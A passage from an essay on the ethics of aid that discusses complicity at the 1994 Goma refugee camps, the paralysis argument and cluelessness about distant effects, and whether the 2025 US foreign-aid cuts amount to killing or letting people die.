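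Compensation is one way to fill the gap, but a funder can compensate victims directly only if someone can identify them. New Incentives could identify the families of the two people the bandit killed. No one can tell which children died of malnutrition because of fishing with nets, so a funder could compensate only the community, for example by paying for proper fishing gear or for food for malnourished children. If it did this wherever it knowingly imposed a large risk, the people there would have more reason to accept the risk, and the net benefit would be larger.

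### The refugee camps at Goma

In the examples so far, the harm has been small compared with the good. The Rwandan refugee camps of 1994 were a much harder case, because the aid helped people who had just committed genocide. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) recounts what happened, using the records of the medical charity MSF and interviews with its staff.

From April to July 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of 800,000 to one million Rwandans, most of them from the Tutsi minority. When a mainly Tutsi rebel army won the war, the defeated soldiers and officials fled and took hundreds of thousands of people with them. Some refugees left under threat, some believed official propaganda, and some feared revenge. Many settled in camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, where a cholera epidemic killed tens of thousands in July.

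MSF and other agencies helped to bring the epidemic under control. They then found that the organisers of the genocide were running the camps. These leaders stole aid, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and used the camps as a base for retaking Rwanda. The agencies had made this easier. At Benaco, a camp in Tanzania, the UN refugee agency paid local officials $24 a month as assistants, although survivors had accused some of them of organising massacres. Leaders also drew up the lists of people who should get food. MSF's vaccination records showed that the leaders greatly exaggerated the numbers, which gave them surplus food to sell or hand out.

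In November 1994, the charities working in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the other refugees. None came, and MSF's national sections disagreed about what to do. The French section left Zaire that month and Tanzania in December. It thought the medical emergency was over and refused to strengthen the killers or make them look legitimate. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed care and because these sections thought they could do more to weaken the leaders' control. The Belgians tried to keep aid out of the leaders' hands, while the Dutch gathered evidence to put pressure on governments. Little had improved by July 1995, so both sections decided to leave, and they had gone by the end of the year.

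The French staff objected to being complicit, or contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for MSF, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, say that the blame for it depends on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and knew or should have known both that they were contributing and that the act they contributed to was wrong;
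- how much they contributed, which depends among other things on how central, direct and reversible the contribution was;
- how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Contributors who were forced or could not have known fail the test of responsibility and are not to blame, however much they contributed. Aid agencies in the camps did not have that excuse, since they knew that the leaders were stealing aid and hiding behind the refugees, but they didn't share the leaders' aims. How much blame they deserved therefore depended mostly on their contribution, which Lepora and Goodin judge to have varied. The decision to set up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians was essential to everything that followed, as was letting camp leaders choose the 300 guards whom the UN refugee agency hired to improve security. Food and water from charities were essential only if the leaders diverted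 them and could not have managed without them.

An agency's blame for complicity does not settle whether it should leave. Lepora and Goodin think every option in the camps was wrong in some way, and that in such cases agencies should choose by the consequences. They approve of the medical help during the cholera epidemic, although it also helped the killers, and they do not think agencies should refuse to help merely to avoid complicity. But they think agencies should withdraw when the harm they contribute to is greater than the good they do directly.

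This is close to the net-benefit rule, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks contributing to a killing counts for more than failing to prevent a death. Such a person would use a higher k and leave sooner. The distribution of benefits and risks also supports leaving sooner. The refugees risked abuse by the leaders but received food and medicine from the same agencies. Tutsi survivors inside Rwanda, whom the leaders intended to kill, faced a greater risk because of the camps and received nothing in return.

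The French section could leave with a fairly clear conscience partly because other agencies stayed and could care for its patients. Its departure therefore probably led to few deaths, but for the same reason it probably did little to weaken the killers. A withdrawal by every agency would have put real pressure on the leaders, but it would also have left hundreds of thousands of people without food, clean water or doctors, and the leaders would have been the last to go hungry because they had guns.

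The camps lasted until October 1996, when Rwanda's new army and its allies in Zaire began breaking them up by force. Hundreds of thousands of refugees went home, while others fled into the forests, where soldiers hunted down and killed many of them. An estimate made in late 1994 that weighed the clinics' benefit to patients against the harm from stolen food would have left out these deaths, although it is unclear whether an earlier withdrawal by all the agencies would have prevented them.

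## Whether a rule against doing harm would forbid giving at all

The aid agencies at Goma could see that camp leaders were stealing food, but nobody can see most of the effects of a gift. A child saved by a bed net may grow up to drive a bus, start a business and have children, which will leave some people better off and others worse off. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim that such distant effects create a serious problem for anyone who believes in a constraint against doing harm, because if harm we cause counts for more than good we do, we ought to do almost nothing.

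### The Paralysis Argument

Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The drive slightly delays other people on the road, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is conceived. Everything that child does is partly a result of the drive, including her effects on traffic and later conceptions.

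Some of these effects are deaths. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. Among 100 people who exist only because of the drive, about one will therefore be in a fatal crash. The drive also prevents about one fatal crash, because the 100 people who would have existed instead would have been in about as many. Over the centuries the deaths on each side may reach thousands or more, and the shopper has no reason to expect more on one side than the other.

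The argument then needs three moral premises:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
2. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good. (Without this, it would be hard to explain why the driver in Foot's example may not run over one man, since he would also be saving five.)
3. Doing good is no better than allowing an equal good to happen.

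Suppose the drive eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and that harm done counts double.

| Choice | Deaths | Lives saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shop | 1,000 caused, × 2 = −2,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Sit still at home | 1,000 allowed = −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Neither buying a pint of milk nor making an ordinary gift to charity does enough good to make up the difference. At $5,500 a life, $1 million spent on bed nets saves about 180 people. With the same distant effects, the total is −820. If the distant effects were 100,000 deaths caused and 100,000 prevented, the gift would be worse than doing nothing even if harm counted only 1% more than good.

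Without the third premise the conclusion wouldn't follow, because if good done also counted double, the drive would score zero, the same as sitting still. MacAskill and Mogensen reject extra weight for good done, using a case in which someone can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let another rescuer use it to save five. She should plainly let the five be saved. But if a weight heavy enough to make it wrong for Foot's driver to kill one to save five also applied to good done, she would have to save the one herself.

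MacAskill and Mogensen think any moral view that implies people should sit still until they starve must contain a mistake. The argument also gives no reason to prefer spending to giving. A donor who buys a car instead of giving also affects traffic, so if the argument works, it rules out buying the car as well as funding the nets.

### Replies from defenders of the constraint

The philosopher James Lenman holds that a conscientious person should normally ignore effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen object that this needs a cut-off, a probability below which an effect doesn't count. Suppose pressing a button gives the presser a small benefit but has a chance, just under the cut-off, of killing one person. Someone about to press it learns that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. She should obviously reconsider, so no single cut-off can be right.

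The case refutes a fixed cut-off, but pressing the button also raises people's risk of death from zero, and nobody has any reason to think that driving to the shop does that.

Another reply is that a shopper doesn't do harm when the deaths come about through other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the case of a dealer who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator, knowing that a competitor will sell them if he doesn't. He should refuse, which suggests that people can do harm through someone else's choices. A further reply is that the chain of events is too long and tangled for the shopper to be doing harm. They answer with a stage illusionist's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. If a volunteer pressed the button on top and a person in the front row died as a result, the volunteer would be a killer however complicated the machine was.

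Neither case is much like the drive, and a distinction in Friederich's (2025) *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* helps to explain why. A cause is insensitive if it would have had the same effect in many other circumstances, as a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, and sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would have prevented the effect. The box kills the person in the front row on any evening, and the dictator will murder people with the weapons in almost any circumstances, but the drive leads to a particular death a century later only if countless other things happen exactly as they do. Friederich thinks that if we held people responsible for everything they cause in this sensitive way, responsibility would spread so widely that it would lose its meaning.

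But sensitivity can't be the whole answer. MacAskill and Mogensen also imagine a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves someone's life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls them earns $1. Rolling them seems wrong, even though the result depends on the slightest movement of the hand.

A better reply is that the drive doesn't change anyone's prospects, because for any particular person, now or in the future, it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Unruh (2023) defends a view of this kind in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. When an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, the deaths the shopper causes count the same as the deaths she would have allowed, so she may drive to buy milk.

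MacAskill and Mogensen had already answered a similar reply with an example from Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance with automatic controls that prevent it from stopping for a pedestrian when more people on board would die if it stopped. The ambulance makes everyone in town safer on average, but most people think it would be wrong for the town to buy it. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that improving everyone's prospects doesn't cancel the constraint against doing harm.

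That is a problem for Unruh's view, but the two cases differ because on those occasions the ambulance can save its passengers only by running someone over, whereas no future road death helps the shopper to get her milk. The dice case is harder to explain. If everybody were as likely to be the person saved as the person killed, Unruh's view would seem to let someone roll the dice for a dollar. This is an objection to the view, but a much weaker one than if the view required people to sit still for life.

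Chappell, in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), considers limiting the constraint to harms that people intend or use as a means, as the doctrine of double effect does. This avoids paralysis because shoppers don't intend distant deaths, but the limited constraint no longer forbids running over the man on the road, since his death is only a side effect. Chappell suspects that the constraint seems strong when we can see or touch the victim and weak when the victim is a stranger in the distant future. If visibility is a poor reason to count one harm more than another, the constraint looks doubtful. Unruh's condition gives the constraint's defenders a better explanation of the difference, because the man on the road faces a much greater risk if the driver keeps going, while the stranger in the future faces no such increase in risk.

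Someone might also object that people cannot complain about an act if they would never have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the argument still applies to people who would have existed anyway, such as a pedestrian hit by a motorist who exists only because of the drive. They expect it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone the drive affected owed their existence to it.

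The argument's weakest claim may be that a person who sits still merely allows what follows. If an earthquake throws a man on top of someone and he stays there until she suffocates, he has killed her by not moving. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but they aren't totally confident that the argument implies we should sit still. If it doesn't, they think it probably implies something almost as bad, such as that we should never plan anything.

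### Cluelessness

Consequentialists can justify the drive because, for them, 1,000 deaths caused and 1,000 prevented cancel out. But they face a problem that philosophers call cluelessness. If distant effects are much larger than the ones a funder can measure, GiveWell's estimates cover only a small part of a bed net's effects.

Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* why the good and bad effects of a gift won't roughly balance in the end. When many independent effects are each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows in proportion to the square root of their number. If a gift had 10,000 such effects, each worth one life, the total would typically be about 80 lives gained or lost. With a million effects it would be about 800. So nobody can know that even helping an old lady across the road will turn out for the best.

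Greaves thinks unforeseeable effects don't matter to a choice when we have no more reason to expect them from one option than from the other. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and in just the same ways. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they don't affect which option has the higher expected value. She calls such cases "simple cluelessness".

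Critics distrust the principle behind this, which is to treat possibilities as equally likely when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. If all we know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red could be one in two (if the possibilities are red and not red) or one in ten (if they are ten different colours). Greaves replies that some limited version of the principle must be right, because the analysis of medical trials relies on one.

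She is more worried about complex cluelessness. Here there are good reasons to expect better distant effects from one choice and good reasons to expect better ones from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is what saving children from malaria does to the size of the population. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.)

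### Saving lives and the size of the population

Saving children may not make a population grow, because parents who lose fewer children may choose to have fewer. Roodman (2014) reviewed the evidence in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, and the number of children a woman could expect to lose before they turned 15 fell from 1.8 to 0.21, so births fell by about two for each child death avoided. If the fall in child deaths caused the whole fall in births, saving lives would shrink populations.

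Roodman doesn't take it literally, because schooling, contraception and women's earnings also reduced births. Over about twenty years, fertility fell from 7.6 to 5.0 births per woman in Kenya but only from 7.1 to 6.7 in neighbouring Uganda. He thinks Kenya's family-planning programme explains much of the difference.

Roodman's conclusion varies by place. Where women are heading towards two births or fewer, parents aim for a certain family size, so saving 1,000 children leads to nearly 1,000 fewer births and the population hardly changes. In places such as Niger and Mali, where couples seemed not to limit births much, the main effect is biological, because a mother whose baby survives keeps breastfeeding, which delays her next pregnancy. Saving 1,000 children there probably prevents only 330 to 500 births, so the population grows by 500 to 670 in the short term. Many bed nets go to countries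 such as Chad, where women still have about six children, so his lower estimates of births prevented may be the better guide to the nets' effect.

Even with an exact figure for the effect on population, a donor wouldn't know whether that effect was good. Mogensen (2019) explains in *Maximal cluelessness* that a larger population puts more strain on land and wildlife but may also produce more inventions, and that many philosophers think it is good in itself for more people to live worthwhile lives. For someone who agrees with them, a smaller effect on population isn't reassuring, because the births that don't happen count against the lives saved.

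The stakes are even higher if population has any effect on the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a grant that saved 1,000 children would do more harm than good if it raised the risk by more than one in ten trillion, a change too small for anyone to detect.

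Mogensen argues that when evidence is this poor, a donor should work with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. One plausible rule then permits any choice unless some alternative is better on every estimate in the range. Suppose $5.5 million spent on bed nets would save 1,000 children from malaria, and estimates of the distant effects run from 5,000 lives lost to 5,000 gained. The overall effect is then between 4,000 lives lost and 6,000 gained. The same money would pay for about 730 treats for seriously ill children through the Make-A-Wish Foundation, at an average of $7,500 each. If the treats have no distant effects, the nets are better on some estimates and worse on others, so a donor who cares only about doing the most good may choose either. The same would be true if the nets saved 2,000 children.

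This conclusion depends on how wide the range is. Mogensen admits he cannot prove that it must include estimates on which the treats do more good, and relies on the intuition that it should. Greaves allows that the sceptical reply may be correct, and that a rational person simply settles on her best probabilities and acts on them, as GiveWell does with deworming. On that approach, a donor who thinks the distant effects are as likely to be good as bad should choose the nets, though with low confidence.

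Friederich answers the population worry more directly. Writers in the 1960s predicted that population growth would bring ecological collapse, but since then life expectancy has risen and child deaths have fallen, helped by better farming. Because those predictions were wrong, there is good reason to give little weight to newer ones like them. This argument is weaker against Mogensen's point about extinction, where even a minute change in risk would be enough to matter.

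Greaves also observes that people and governments make most large decisions, such as choosing a career, having a child or going to war, without knowing how to weigh the long-run reasons on each side. Most of us make such choices anyway, and it would be odd to demand more certainty before paying for a bed net.

### Aiming at the distant future instead

MacAskill and Mogensen suggest escaping paralysis by working for the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of a catastrophic pandemic. The benefits might then be large enough to justify the unforeseen harms. But unless someone's whole life served that goal, most of what she did would still be forbidden, so the constraint would be about as demanding as consequentialism. According to Friederich, Greaves has also recommended aiming at the distant future as a response to complex cluelessness.

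Friederich doubts that it avoids the problem, because attempts to protect the distant future can easily backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might make a first strike more tempting, and research on dangerous viruses might cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. Evaluators can check a bed-net charity's record for side effects, but nobody can do the same for a plan to prevent extinction. If harm done counts double, such a plan must be more than twice as likely to lower the risk as to raise it by the same amount, which is hard to establish.

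### A known benefit and a remote possible harm

A donor who hesitates because a gift might one day do harm should ask whether harm is more likely if she gives than if she spends the money on something else. Mogensen retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who is supposed to have rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible results, but Kühberger was right to jump in, because he had no reason to think this boy more dangerous than any other. The passer-by at Singer's pond can ignore the possibility that a rescued child will go on to do great harm, and so can a donor who believes in a constraint against doing harm, provided she accepts something like Unruh's view.

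A donor can't ignore a harm that her gift makes more likely. Cheap bed nets do lead some families to fish with them, and a large inflow of foreign money may lead a ministry to neglect its clinics. Researchers can look for these effects, which raise the risk for people who live nearby, so they belong in the estimate, with whatever extra weight she gives to harm done.

Population lies between these cases, because there is reason to expect an effect but no agreement on whether it is good or bad. This uncertainty is a reason to pay for better evidence, and perhaps to fund family planning alongside nets where women want it. But it is a poor reason to let a child die of malaria, since the donor would give up a benefit she can estimate to avoid a harm that may turn out to be a benefit.

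## Ending aid that people depend on: killing or letting die

A family that never receives a bed net is as badly off as it would have been without donors. A patient who loses free HIV drugs after ten years is in a different position, because her treatment, her clinic and perhaps her government's budget depend on continued funding. In 2025 the United States stopped funding, at least for a time, treatment that millions of people depended on.

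### What the United States cut

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. Four days later his administration told the organisations it funded to stop work. *PEPFAR pause destabilized South African HIV care system* (Schneider, 2026) reports that after about two weeks the administration issued a waiver for HIV drugs and other services it considered lifesaving, but kept the rest of PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, shut. In March it announced it was cancelling 83% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had managed most American aid. USAID formally closed on 1 July. According to the public radio station WBHM, the administration accused the agency of misspending billions and said it "has little to show since the end of the Cold War". The State Department took over what was left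 and later reinstated a small share of the cancelled programmes.

USAID's spending fell by 23%, much less than 83%, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, from $32.5 billion to $25.0 billion, and its new commitments fell by 43%, according to the Center for Global Development. (The OECD's figure of a 56.9% fall is for the calendar year and covers every American agency.) The freeze began nearly four months into the fiscal year, cancelled contracts still cost money, and officials reversed some decisions under pressure from Congress. Humanitarian aid had the largest cut in dollars, with new commitments falling from $9.2 billion to $3.5 billion. USAID's total spending fell by 57% in Yemen and 49% in Somalia.

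As many as 3.7 million people may have lost their HIV drugs in the first three months of 2025, but by September the number on treatment had nearly recovered, to about 20.1 million, 1% fewer than a year earlier. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) compared records from 31,628 clinics and outreach services before and after the freeze. Other services recovered less. Over the year, clinics carried out 18% fewer HIV tests and started 24% fewer patients on treatment, and PEPFAR lost about a quarter of its front-line health workers (62,541 people). Clinics that stopped reporting had been treating about 442,000 people, and the records don't show what happened to them. New clinics were treating 371,000, some of whom may be the same patients.

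At one Ugandan hospital that PBS visited, a single doctor was left to care for about 3,200 HIV patients, where there had been four doctors. In South Africa, Schneider reports, clinics cut back even where the United States had not funded them directly. The United States had paid for only about a fifth of the country's HIV programme, but this included counsellors and the workers who traced patients after they stopped coming.

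The United States now negotiates health aid country by country. Zambia rejected its first offer but signed an agreement in October 2026 under which the United States plans to provide $1.52 billion. South Africa had no agreement by mid-2026. A $115 million bridging fund had expired, and WUSA9 reported that charities there were receiving American HIV money one month at a time.

### How many people died

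Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that no one had died because of the cuts and called the models that estimated deaths "fake". A single death would disprove the first claim, and the ONE Campaign, which lobbies for aid, names several. In the city of Bo in Sierra Leone, many people with HIV lost access to their medicine between March and May 2025. Three of them, aged 27, 32 and 39, died before it was available again. The total number of deaths from the cuts is much harder to establish.

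The largest estimate comes from a study in The Lancet, which projected more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The researchers sorted 133 countries by how much USAID money they had received per person and compared their death rates from 2001 to 2021, adjusting for income, schooling, water supply and other differences. Countries with high USAID funding had 65% fewer HIV deaths than those with little or none (Fortune, 2025), and their death rates from all causes were 15% lower. The researchers concluded that USAID had prevented nearly 92 million deaths in 21 years, then simulated the effects of cutting its funding by 83% in 2025 and ending it from 2026.

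That scenario was far harsher than what happened. The study probably overstates USAID's past effect too. It estimates that USAID prevented 25.5 million HIV deaths by 2021, about as many as the American government claims for all of PEPFAR up to 2025, although USAID ran only about 60% of PEPFAR's work. Other donors tend to support the same countries, so some of the effect is probably theirs. Projected deaths also depend heavily on the scenario. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports a later projection that cuts by all donors together could cause 9.4 million deaths if current trends continue and 22.6 million if the cuts are severe. The lower figure is smaller than the 14 million projected for USAID alone.

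Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used a simpler method:

lives lost = lives saved per dollar × dollars cut

In December 2025 the Center for Global Development (2025) estimated that saving a life cost $3,457 through health aid and $17,837 through humanitarian aid. Health spending had fallen by $3.1 billion and humanitarian spending by $1.9 billion between 2024 and 2025, which implied about a million deaths in a year. Measuring the change from 2023 instead implied about 510,000 deaths.

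The formula's weakness is its first term, which is an average over everything a programme does, while a manager who loses a third of the budget will try to protect whatever keeps people alive. HIV drugs were only 16% of the cost of Uganda's HIV programme in 2022, so managers could keep buying them and cut other things. PEPFAR largely did this. With better data in 2026, the centre concluded that deaths in the first fiscal year were probably much lower than it had forecast, except perhaps in humanitarian crises.

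Brooke Nichols, a disease modeller at Boston University, runs a tracker that estimates deaths from interrupted services. In July 2025 it estimated that nearly 108,000 adults and more than 224,000 children had already died. For HIV alone, her team estimates about 180,000 deaths in the first year across more than 50 countries.

All of these figures are calculations, and nobody had checked them against recorded deaths until December 2026. NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* (2026) describes research in Zambia led by Dean Karlan, who was USAID's chief economist until he resigned in February 2025. USAID had supported HIV clinics in some provinces, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had supported them in others. The freeze disrupted the CDC's work for a week or two and USAID's for several months, so Karlan's team could compare the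 two sets of provinces to separate the effect of the freeze from other changes in the country.

In the three months after the shutdown, HIV testing fell by 22% and the number of people starting preventive drugs fell by 44%. From November 2025 to April 2026, 14% more pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and tuberculosis cases rose by 21%. Deaths among patients on treatment in the USAID provinces began to climb 10 to 15 months after the freeze and ended up 26% higher, which the researchers estimate as 625 extra deaths.

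The result assumes that deaths in both sets of provinces would otherwise have followed the same trend. If so, 625 is more likely to be too low than too high, because the CDC's provinces also lost some services, and clinics may not hear of the deaths of patients who have stopped coming. Deaths rose after the fiscal year for which the Center for Global Development lowered its estimate, so the number of people on treatment in September 2025 was a poor predictor of how many would die the following spring. Nichols thinks her own HIV estimate is somewhat low compared with the Zambian figures. The State Department told NPR that it takes reports of rising deaths seriously, but that statement doesn't deny that deaths rose.

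The cuts may also have killed people through violence. Aid projects in the Philippines seem to have provoked attacks, but ending aid can also make fighting worse. The Center for Global Development repeated and extended a study of African conflicts and found that deaths in armed conflict rose by 5% after the cuts.

The cuts had probably killed at least 100,000 people by late 2026, and possibly several times as many. Reaching 14 million deaths would require cuts that have not happened.

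### McMahan's tests

Using "killed" in that sentence takes a side in a dispute among philosophers about whether ending such aid is killing or letting die. HIV patients who lose their drugs die of AIDS, which the United States did not give them. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) discusses cases like this, in which someone takes away help that was keeping another person alive.

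He starts from pairs of cases. An enemy who takes a firefighter's net from under a falling man kills him, but a firefighter who moves her own net to catch other falling people lets the man die. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes a similar pair, in which either an enemy sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's respirator or a doctor switches it off with official approval. The physical movements are the same in each pair, so something else must distinguish killing from letting die.

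McMahan thinks it depends on three things:

- whether the person who takes the aid away is the one who provided it;
- whether the aid keeps working by itself or needs more from the provider;
- whether the aid is already working when it is taken away.

Under McMahan's rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, taking aid away merely allows harm if the agent provided the aid and it either needs more from the agent or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, taking it away counts as doing harm. One of McMahan's examples resembles cancelling a grant. A man gives his accountant power of attorney, then learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a remote village. The man phones to stop the payment. On McMahan's account, he lets the villagers die, although he has acted. Woollard reaches the same verdict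 about cancelling a direct debit to charity.

| Case | Provided by the United States? | Needs more from it? | Already working? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's monthly HIV drugs stop | Yes | Yes, new pills every month | Yes | Letting die |
| Officials cancel a grant for a clinic that has not opened | Yes | Yes | No | Letting die |
| American food stays in a warehouse until it spoils | Yes | Yes, someone has to deliver it | No | Letting die |

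By these tests the government let people die in all three cases, but this settles little about blame, as the warehouse case shows. In July 2025 The Atlantic reported that the United States was about to burn nearly 500 tonnes of emergency biscuits that had expired in Dubai. Delivering them in time would have cost very little compared with the good they could have done. Like Rachels's man with the spare sandwich, an official who lets food expire while children go hungry has done something terrible even if he has killed nobody.

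The tests are also less reliable than the table suggests. Suppose a woman gives a starving man a loaf and takes it back before he eats any. She provided the loaf and it had not begun to help him, so the rule, read literally, implies that she only let him starve. That is hard to believe, and the natural explanation is that the loaf already belonged to him. The philosopher Matthew Hanser calls such cases "preventing people from being saved", which he thinks is no worse than letting them die unless the resources they need belong to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall likewise thinks that whether it is wrong to deny people resources depends largely on who has a right to them.

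Who owned the drugs matters in judging the 2025 freeze. Withholding next year's drugs is like stopping the accountant, but forbidding a clinic to hand out pills already on its shelves is more like snatching back the loaf, at least if the pills belonged to the clinic or the country's health ministry.

It is also unclear who provided the aid. Congress had voted for the money, and the president's administration stopped it. If the man in McMahan's example had told his accountant to pay for the village and the accountant had refused, the accountant couldn't excuse himself by saying that the man had a right to withhold the money. McMahan allows one person to act on another's behalf, but whether the administration was acting for American taxpayers or against their representatives is a constitutional question, which opponents of the cuts took to court. By McMahan's tests, a cut that Congress votes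 for is easier to describe as letting die than one a president imposes alone.

McMahan himself doubted how much it matters whether an act is killing or letting die. In a passage quoted on the page *doing and allowing*, he imagines a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole life of the additional person who would die.

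### Withholding and withdrawing treatment

Doctors face the same problem when they choose between stopping treatment and never starting it. In 1993 Britain's highest court allowed doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, a young man in a persistent vegetative state. The judges considered this letting him die. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu disagree. On their account, people let something happen when it would have happened if they had made no decision. If the doctors had made no decision, Bland would have kept living with the tube in place, so removing it caused his death. If they had instead not replaced the bag of liquid food when it ran out, they would have let him die.

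Persson and Savulescu also object that McMahan's tests are circular. He counts aid as needing more from the provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even when it would continue without anyone doing anything. Property is a matter of what people are entitled to do, so they suspect that he classifies some withdrawals as letting die because he already thinks they are permissible. If so, classifying them as letting die cannot explain why they are permissible.

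The example of the tube and the bag fits government aid closely. Cancelling a grant halfway through is like removing the tube, because the payments would otherwise have continued, while letting a grant expire without renewing it is like leaving the bag empty. Both happened in 2025. Between 21 January and the end of September, the government made only one new award of more than $2 million from its main disaster-relief account, and the shortage of new awards gradually overtook cancellations as a cause of the fall in spending. A patient whose clinic has its grant cancelled in March loses the same drugs as one whose clinic's grant expires in September, and it would be strange if the government had done something far worse to the first patient.

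Persson and Savulescu conclude more generally that causing a death is not in itself harder to justify than letting someone die. They reason that stopping a treatment causes death, and that it would be absurd to forbid a doctor to stop a treatment the doctor was permitted never to start, other things being equal.

Medical guidance in Britain and the United States also generally treats withholding and withdrawing treatment as morally equivalent, though many doctors find withdrawing harder. One argument for this is that if stopping were worse, doctors would hesitate to try treatments that might not work, and some patients would miss treatments that would have helped them. Donors could hesitate in the same way. A 2011 estimate put the full cost of HIV treatment at $600 per person per year, so $1 million pays for a year's treatment for about 1,670 people. If donors had to set aside thirty years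 of funding for each patient who started the drugs, the same sum would cover only about 55 people. A strict rule against stopping might have prevented PEPFAR from starting at all.

But doctors usually withdraw treatment because it no longer helps or the patient doesn't want it, whereas the HIV drugs were working and the patients wanted them. The closer medical case is taking a respirator from one patient to save five others. Many people think that is permissible, but only because it saves the five. Someone who defends an aid cut by comparing it to the respirator case has to show who was saved with the money.

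### People who planned around the aid

Even if stopping treatment is no worse in itself than never starting it, the people affected may have made plans while receiving it. In April 2025, journalists for NPR's *Haunted by hopelessness* (2025) met Zambians whose HIV medicine had run out. The United States had given Zambia $240 million for its HIV work in 2024. People there complained that the US cuts came without warning or a handover plan, but acknowledged that the country had come to depend on American money.

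This kind of dependence can leave people worse off than if the aid had never come. If the Ugandan charity that hired some villages' only health volunteers had then left, those villages would have had none. A ministry that expects a donor to keep supplying HIV drugs will spend its own budget on something else, and cannot set up a supply chain in a few weeks. When aid has pushed out the alternatives, a donor who stops suddenly is, on almost any moral account, responsible for part of the gap, because it would not exist without the donor.

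American law treats rescue similarly. In most states a stranger has no general duty to save a drowning man, but someone who starts a rescue can be liable if he abandons it after others have relied on him, for example by not calling for help themselves. The rule lets him stop as long as he doesn't leave the man worse off than he found him.

For aid, this means a duty to give notice. African governments whose HIV programmes PEPFAR supports had already committed to taking responsibility for the services by 2030. The Maryknoll Office for Global Concerns (2025) reports that researchers called for a five-year plan to hand over the funding, and that eleven senior African health officials wrote to The Lancet that such a plan was feasible. A five-year handover would have let the United States stop paying without interrupting anyone's treatment.

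Defenders of the cuts can fairly tell a finance minister that nobody promised anything, since Congress votes on aid every year, every government knows that, and the minister could have prepared for a cut. That is a poor answer to a patient who could not prepare, and who had good reason to expect more pills after officials had renewed the aid for more than twenty years.

Another argument for ending aid comes from Deaton's worry that it lets governments neglect their people. If he is right, governments should have stepped in when aid was cut, and some did. Nigeria's lawmakers quickly approved an extra $200 million for health, and its health minister said that responsibility for Nigerians' health care rested with Nigerians. But American health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million, and the Center for Global Development calls Nigeria's response exceptional among countries with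 similar incomes. South Africa, which is much richer, also pledged more. The cuts did make some governments pay more, but too little and too late to replace the lost aid. A five-year handover would have given governments the same reason to pay more, with less risk to patients.

### Whether the distinction applies to governments

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule would reject most of this discussion. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they considered statistical research estimating that each execution in the United States deters about eighteen murders. They argued that if this is true, a government that refuses to execute murderers is choosing a policy under which more innocent people die, and it can't excuse itself by saying that it merely failed to prevent those deaths. Private people can perhaps refrain from acting, but a government always chooses between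 policies, including the policy of leaving things as they are.

Many researchers doubt the estimate of eighteen, but the argument about governments doesn't depend on it. Applied to aid, the argument implies that if the same number of people die, there is no moral difference between cancelling HIV treatment, letting the grants run out and never having funded it. On this view, a government that never started PEPFAR would be as responsible for the deaths as one that closed it.

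The legal scholar Carol Steiker replied that an execution is a deliberate killing by the state, whereas murders are other people's crimes. If the two were equivalent, a government would also have to execute murderers' relatives if that deterred enough murders, which hardly anyone accepts. Critics of governments often rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm too. For example, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Refugees* asks whether some of Western states' practices towards refugees show that these states are not innocent bystanders, a question that makes sense only if governments can be bystanders.

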